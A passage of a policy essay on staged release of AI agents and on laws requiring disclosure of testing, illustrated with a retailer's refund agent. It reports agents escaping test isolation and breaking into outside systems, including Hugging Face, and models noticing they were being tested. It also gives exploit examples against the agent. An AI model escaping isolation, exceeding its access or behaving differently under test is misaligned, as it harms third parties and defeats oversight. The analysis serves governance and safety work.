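The scheme expands permissions to "nearby" uses and contexts, but "nearby" is easier to define for drones than for language models. A drone tested in daylight can be tested at dusk before it flies at night. The intermediate step between an agent that can look up orders and one that can also pay refunds is less clear. Limiting refunds to £20 is one way to make the step smaller.

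### Drugs, driverless cars and European sandboxes

Bakirtzis and colleagues cite drug approval as proof that staged certification can work. Companies usually give a new drug to a few dozen people in phase 1, up to several hundred patients in phase 2, and several hundred to a few thousand in phase 3. The early trials mainly test safety and dosage, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. A serious reaction that none of 3,000 trial patients had could still affect up to 1,000 of the first million people who take the drug.

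Monitoring has to continue after approval. American regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a further trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it. The drug had not changed, whereas an AI company may update its model several times during a release.

California has issued separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and offering them to the public. In October 2023 the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise's cars had by then driven millions of miles without a driver. Because the permits were separate, the state could let Cruise keep testing with a safety driver. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. A regulator can't properly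 judge whether a company is ready for the next stage if the company controls the evidence and withholds part of it.

The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a national authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system before it goes on the market. The company and the authority agree on a plan. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines under the Act, but it is still liable for harm to others. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use in its conformity assessment.

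Providers of Annex III systems can also test in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, for up to six months with a possible six-month extension. They generally need the consent of the people taking part, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The second condition is easy to meet for a program that ranks job applicants, because the employer can ignore the ranking, but harder to meet for an agent that pays out money. A market surveillance authority has to approve the test, but unless national law requires an explicit decision, the Act treats the test as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, even if the authority missed the deadline because it was understaffed.

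### The restricted releases of 2026

Several AI companies restricted access to their most capable models in 2026. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its cyber capabilities. Hatheway acknowledges that people saw this as responsible, but objects that the public had to rely on the discretion of a few executives.

In June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. An executive order that month had created a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he didn't like the government picking the customers.

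On 7 August, before GPT-6 Astra had left the company, OpenAI paused internal work on the model until it had stricter security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concludes that with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That capability put Astra at the Critical level, so it needed stronger safeguards. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

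Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Access began with the Fairwind programme, which vets organisations and admits only approved teams (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). According to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*, a wider release would have to wait until Google finished testing with US agencies and trusted partners. Kavukcuoglu announced the wider release on 13 October. It covered developers and paying subscribers, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

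The restricted stage lasted less than half of the 20 business days in the AEF-1 standard for independent evaluations, unless partners had started before the announcement. The results in Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* concern the model's usefulness. For example, Google said its programmers submitted over 35 per cent more agent-written code and had to reverse nearly a third fewer changes. The article mentions no failures that partners found.

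Google also published a 217-page safety report and a shorter model card. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that the card says the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", and complains that it was often impossible to tell what the scores in the safety report meant. A secret threshold can still restrain a company, but outsiders can't tell whether it was strict or whether the company changed it after seeing the results.

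OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest published example of problems found through staged release. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw it fail in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then wrote new tests based on those failures, changed the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

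Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention. This is good evidence that a limited stage can reveal failures that fixed tests miss, but weaker evidence that the new safeguards worked, because the replay covered only known problems and OpenAI itself judged the severity of the missed actions.

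### Early users and rare failures

A release stage limited to vetted security teams is safer but reveals little about misuse, because these teams are unlikely to use the model as the public does. Their requests may also resemble tests, which could change the model's behaviour.

A company can partly correct for this by making its next group more representative. If the retailer chooses 1 per cent of all customers at random, it should get about 1 per cent of the thieves. But a thief who discovers a flaw while refunds are limited to £20 has a good reason to keep it secret until the limit rises to £2,000. So before raising the limit, the retailer should pay people to attack the agent and report what they find.

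Rare failures are harder to catch. If the agent fails catastrophically once in 10 million tasks, a limited release of 200,000 tasks has only a 2 per cent chance of revealing the failure. The general release of 20 million tasks would produce two such failures on average. More stages would not help much, because any stage large enough to reveal the failure could also cause the harm.

The retailer can still limit the loss from a single failure by permanently capping refunds, which works even for errors it has never seen. Staged release works best for failures that are common enough to notice and mild enough to recover from. For severe and irreversible failures, a company needs other evidence before the first stage, or a limit that makes them impossible.

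### Pressure to shorten stages

A developer loses more by waiting when a rival has just released a comparable model. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can still hold a model back in a competitive market, but customers have no assurance that it will do so again.

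A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the advantage of rushing. It could require a minimum amount of evidence, such as 200,000 monitored tasks, so that two weeks without an incident would not be enough. It would also need a minimum duration, because a company could finish the tasks faster by adding users, which would increase the harm from a failure that takes time to notice.

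### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no way back, just as if they had leaked.

The developer can still release the model in stages before publishing it, for example by first offering it as an online service. In 2019, OpenAI instead published GPT-2 in four versions of increasing size over about nine months. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, has defended this caution as necessary and responsible, and says OpenAI shared what it learned at each stage, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company*. But OpenAI couldn't take back any version once it was published, and a larger model may have abilities that the smaller ones lacked. An online service is also an incomplete test because its users can't modify the model freely, so the developer would have to test fine-tuned versions as well.

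### Where testing begins

Internal use is also a stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Employees who use a model for practical work may give it access to the internet, company messages and code. The model may also write code for its successor, so a fault could affect the successor before anyone outside the company has used either model.

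In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside organisations' systems. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public never had access to the versions involved in the OpenAI incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to a plane on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers. The schedule of 10,000, 200,000 and 20 million tasks leaves out any harm from the initial tests, which is reasonable for scripted conversations but not for an agent that can act on real computers.

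Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, made a related objection in Fortune (2025). He said that gradual roll-outs may expose the real world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. This is a good reason not to substitute a small release for testing. The incidents suggest that some tests carry the same risk, so the first gate should come before a developer gives a capable model tools, and someone should already be watching the model and able to stop it.

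OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolation. IT之家 reports that a model in training still got limited internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

Isolation also makes a test less informative, because a model that can't reach the internet can't show how it would behave there. Good behaviour in isolation is therefore limited evidence for giving the model access. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own conduct once it has wider access. The developer could make this transition gradually too, for example by connecting the model to a copy of one website, then to the site itself, and later to others.

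The certification rules mostly don't apply at this stage, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A test that a developer plans as a simulation would normally be exempt, even if the agent then gets out of the simulation.

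## Duties to disclose what was and was not tested

The people who test an AI system and release it in stages know roughly what they did not test, but buyers, regulators and the public know only what those people tell them. Several laws now require developers to disclose information, but mostly about the tests they ran.

### What a duty can cover

The most familiar kind of disclosure covers test methods and results. A regulator can use them to repeat a test, and a buyer can use them to compare two products if both reports give the same details. The public benefits mostly through researchers and journalists who know how to interpret the scores.

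The limits of the tests matter most to buyers. A shop with many Polish customers needs to know that nobody tested the agent in Polish. The shop can then run its own tests, restrict the agent to English or buy something else. A regulator that collects this information from many companies can see which conditions the whole industry leaves untested.

A developer may also have to disclose failures it has already seen in the system. Buyers can then work around them, for example by having staff handle the kinds of refund the system gets wrong. A regulator needs enough detail to reproduce a failure, while the public may need only a warning until the developer fixes it.

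Incident reports cover harm and near misses after release. They usually go to a regulator, which can look for patterns across companies. Other businesses that use the same model also need to hear about incidents, because their systems may fail in the same way. An incident can also reveal a condition that nobody had thought of, and that a pre-release report therefore could not have mentioned.

### A coverage statement for the retailer's agent

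A coverage statement is a written account of which conditions the testers tried, which they didn't, and how hard they tried to make the system fail. The retailer's auditor could fit one on a page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Agent 3.2, with its model, system prompt and fraud filter as of 12 March 2026 |
| Conditions tested | English; up to six turns; tools for looking up orders and paying refunds; refunds of up to £200 |
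| Number of tests | 500 separately written conversations: 450 ordinary requests and 50 attempts to get another customer's refund |
| Results | 485 acceptable; 11 rude or confusing replies; 4 refusals of valid refunds; no refund to the wrong person |
| Known conditions not tested | Other languages (about 2 per cent of the retailer's conversations); more than six turns (about 6 per cent); refunds above £200, which the software blocks |
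| Any other condition | Not tested |
| Elicitation effort | Two testers spent 40 hours in total on the fraud attempts; no automated search; black-box access plus the agent's written reasoning |
| Signs that the agent recognised the tests | Its reasoning mentioned a test in 60 of the 500 conversations, including 35 of the 50 fraud attempts; nobody examined its internal activity |
| Expiry | 12 March 2027, or any earlier change to the model, system prompt, filter, tools or languages |

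A second shop thinking of buying the same agent would learn from the certificate only that the agent passed. If the shop also knew that none of the 500 tests ended in a refund to the wrong person, it could work out the upper limit of 0.6 per cent on the rate of such refunds.

The coverage statement shows that this figure is of little use for judging the risk from thieves. Only 50 tests involved someone trying to steal a refund. The agent passed them all, which gives a limit of about 6 per cent for such attempts. But in 35 of those tests, the agent wrote that it might be in a test. If the shop counts only the other 15, the limit rises to 18 per cent. Even this could be too low, since the agent may have recognised some of those as tests without writing it down. For ordinary requests, the limit is still about 0.7 per cent.

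The shop also has to replace the retailer's traffic figures with its own. If 30 per cent of its customers write in Polish, the tests provide no upper bound on how often the agent fails those customers. The shop could ask for tests in Polish before it buys.

The shop now has a good reason to set a low cap on refunds until someone has tested fraud more thoroughly. The agent may still be safe, because a limit of 18 per cent is also compatible with no thefts.

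### What the law requires

None of the main rules requires a full list of untested conditions:

| Rule | Who receives the test information | Disclosure of untested conditions | Who receives incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public, in summary | None | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public, in summary | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
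| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Organisations that use the system | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect performance or create risks | National authorities |
| EU code of practice | The Commission's AI Office | Foreseeable conditions in which the developer's safety argument fails | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

An ordinary customer-service agent falls outside all four, unless the retailer itself trains one of the world's largest models. The agent's coverage statement would therefore be voluntary or required by a buyer's contract.

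### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must state "the languages supported", the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

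A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

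SB 53 requires a developer to list the languages its model supports, but not the languages in which it tested for dangerous behaviour. A reader could easily assume that the developer tested in every language listed. The law also prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a summary that implied broader testing than took place, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

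Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of such an incident is narrow enough that a developer may not have to report it when an agent breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion, the incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

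The public can't request these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries at least give the government some information about the period before release, a stage at which agents have already caused harm.

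New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after an amendment the governor signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a transparency report with the same contents as California's. Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, at 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A large developer that fails to report an incident, or publishes a misleading statement, faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

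New York also withholds incident reports from the public, and its first annual summary isn't due until 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties. The Act gives no right to sue to a buyer who relied on a misleading report.

An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law aligns only partly or vaguely with ten principles for governing AI, and asks whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu complain that California kept the vetoed bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them. Their description is fair, but a published claim has some value even if no one verifies it at the time, because it gives the attorney general something specific to investigate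 if a later incident contradicts it.

### The European rules

The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use to deployers, the organisations that use the systems in their work. The instructions must state the level of accuracy "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated" and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. They must also cover circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

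These duties cover known failures and some of the limits of the tests. A company that sells a program for ranking CVs, and knows it never tested the program on Polish CVs, could hardly deny that a Polish CV is a foreseeable circumstance. It might still argue that it has no evidence that the ranking gets worse. Article 13 doesn't settle this, because it covers circumstances that may change performance but doesn't directly cover gaps in testing. The instructions have to describe performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". Job applicants have no right under Article 13 to see the instructions.

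Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. These reports describe harm, and they show that a condition was missing from the tests only if someone investigates the cause and compares it with the test records.

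The code of practice, which the European Commission (2025) published for the riskiest general-purpose models, comes closest to requiring a coverage statement. It is voluntary, and its drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the duties it addresses, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs the code must prepare a model report before release. The report has to include:

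- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" in which that justification "would no longer hold";
- the company's assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems;
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with an account of the tasks, the scoring and how the testers elicited the model's abilities;
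- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had.

A developer might write that its argument about biological weapons fails if users can fine-tune the model or get past its filter. This shows a regulator the limits of the evidence, even though the code doesn't require the developer to list everything it left untested.

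The company must also update the report when one of those conditions arises, when the model gets new tools, or when something seriously undermines the validity of the tests outside the laboratory, which could include evidence that the model recognises tests. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish updating the report before it puts the changed version on the market. For its most capable models, it must normally send a new version of the report at least every six months, so a paper coverage statement with a one-year expiry would be out of date before it expired.

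The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it may accept the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as the company supplies an interim report explaining its reasons for going ahead. The code calls for a published summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

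After an incident, signatories have to report the chain of events and the root cause, including the inputs involved and any safeguards that failed. One of the code's recitals states that this information is often scattered and may be lost by the time a company realises what has happened, so companies need to keep records beforehand. The recital also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that reassurance, a company's lawyers would have more reason to interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

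### Voluntary standards

Voluntary standards give more detail than the laws on how to report test results so that readers can interpret them. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that model cards, the short documents many developers used as a basis for their reporting, have no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. STREAM, a standard published in 2025, fills part of this gap for tests of chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a threat, how they scored it, how hard they tried to elicit the ability and what human performance they compared it with. Readers can then judge how much a low score means. STREAM mainly covers tests that a developer ran, so it complements rather than replaces a list of untested conditions.

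*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compared STREAM and other formats and found that none combined a reporting framework with records of test runs and descriptions of the benchmarks. The paper's own system automatically collects published results and traces each one to the specific measurement behind it. It traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to the accuracy on one part of a smaller set called MATH-500. Someone who saw only the headline score would think the test had covered more than it did.

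Reuel and colleagues chose automatic collection because earlier attempts to make evaluators fill in long forms had little success. But software can collect only what someone has published. Their cards omit many decisions that are rarely made public, such as pilot runs and commitments made before testing, for which they refer readers to preregistration systems. Developers also seldom publish what they didn't test, so they would have to write that part of a coverage statement themselves.

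Large buyers could insist that vendors disclose what was and was not tested. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, proposes that US agencies buy only systems that come with evidence of what someone checked, by what method and with how much uncertainty. Public evaluations would then show what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. In cryptography, federal purchasing rules have already created a market for products validated against a government standard. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing centre, now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, that might gain from a similar market. The same approach could work for the second shop if it is a large enough customer for the vendor to want to keep.

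### Reports from outsiders

Customers and independent researchers will find failures that neither the developer nor the auditor looked for. Suppose a customer discovers that the agent pays a refund to anyone who pastes in an order confirmation. A useful report would give the agent's version, the message the customer sent, how to reproduce the failure and what a thief could gain. The customer may not know where to send the report, and may fear getting into trouble for having tried the exploit.

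In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a process for reporting flaws in AI systems, modelled on how software companies handle security flaws. Researchers would use a standard form, and developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and offer a safe harbour to people who follow the rules. A shared coordination system would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. Sharing reports is especially useful for AI because many products use the same underlying model, and a trick that works on one model often works on others.

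The law does less for these reporters than for developers. California and New York both let members of the public report a critical safety incident, but officials "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. A flaw that hasn't yet hurt anyone usually won't qualify as an incident. Under the EU code, signatories should tell users and other companies how to report serious incidents directly. This helps, but it also leaves out flaws found before they cause harm.

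Outside reports can add to the "known failures" in a coverage statement, but they can't supply a failure rate, because nobody knows how many customers pasted in a confirmation and got the correct answer. If one agent has ten reports and another has two, the first may just have more users.

### What developers disclose in practice

Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They looked for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as how the tester prompted the model and the maximum length of its answers. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result, the outsiders had disclosed 16.6 per cent of these settings and the developers 0.0 per cent.

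They also checked how much of the information in their framework was publicly available for each benchmark, and the median was 10.7 per cent. The figure is low partly because the framework is ambitious, and most benchmark authors had never agreed to supply all the information in it. The software may also have missed details published in unusual places. Many of the results concern general ability, not safety, so the figures are at best indirect evidence about the tests behind a safety claim.

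Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs, which may be the most worrying figure for a buyer. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. A buyer can usually see only one score, and there is a good chance that another tester would get a noticeably different one. Testers may have used different settings, or one may have made a mistake, but a reader can't tell which unless the settings are disclosed.

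Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. Most of the results in this collection would probably be fragile in the first sense, though some may still be correct.

Evidence about system cards is less precise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that the cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods, and that the format varies between companies and even between audits. Some evaluators publish more detailed accounts separately. The paper also cites analyses that found a decline in the quality of reporting.

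The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed some questions and added new companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, but IBM scored 95, which shows that a developer can disclose far more than most do.

### Arguments against disclosure

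The auditor of the retailer's agent can't list conditions they haven't thought of, but they don't need to, because the entry "Any other condition: not tested" covers them. However, buyers can't learn about specific surprises from this entry, such as customers who send their own AI agents to argue for a refund. The retailer can find these in its logs and in incident reports, then name them in the next statement.

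A more practical worry is that a thief who reads the statement will try the agent in Polish. Taylor answers a similar objection to publishing tests by pointing out that the algorithms protecting US federal systems are public, and that experts trust the newest ones because the government developed them openly. The analogy is weaker than it looks because a language model has nothing like the secret key that keeps a public cipher secure and that its owner can replace. Repairing a flaw in a model may mean retraining it.

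How much a disclosure helps thieves depends on how specific it is. A list of untested languages is very useful to buyers and gives away little, since a thief can try the system in Polish in a minute without the list. The exact wording of a successful fraud would help thieves much more, so only the developer and the regulator should have it until the flaw is fixed.

Companies can also report selectively. An agent that pays the wrong person in 1 per cent of conversations has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 tests without making that mistake. If its developer runs 20 sets of 300 tests and publishes only the best, the chance of having an error-free set to publish is about 63 per cent. Requiring developers to register each test before running it, and to report every run, would prevent this more effectively than requiring a longer report.

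Because the samples in the EU code are random, a company can't pick the most flattering conversations. But five samples are too few to reveal many failures. If an agent fails 3 per cent of tests, there is only a 14 per cent chance that the five samples include a failure. They are more useful for checking whether the tests were realistic and the scoring sensible, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. A company can still lie, as Volkswagen did, so someone has to check a sample of the disclosures.

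Disclosure also does little if it doesn't cover the behaviour that matters. New York City's law on auditing hiring tools appears too narrow to change what employers do, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. SB 53's coverage of incidents may also be too narrow.

Long reports often go unread, and a company can hide an unfavorable result deep in one. Few buyers, for example, will study the 217 pages that Google published about Gemini 4 Argon. Reuel and colleagues give researchers and policymakers different views of the same evidence, which seems better than choosing between a long report and a short one. A buyer could read the one-page coverage statement and leave the full record to an insurer, a competitor or a journalist with a reason to look for mistakes. Regulators could require every company to list the same items in the same order,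 so that a missing entry is easy to notice.

Finally, developers may train on published tests, either deliberately or because the questions end up in data from the internet. To limit this, the auditor can leave the questions out of the coverage statement, publish only the conditions, the counts and the scoring rule, and show the 500 conversations only to the regulator. Developers would still know that the agent will face fraud attempts in English, and might train it to resist those and neglect Polish. A buyer who reads the list of untested languages would at least know to ask how the agent handles fraud attempts in Polish.
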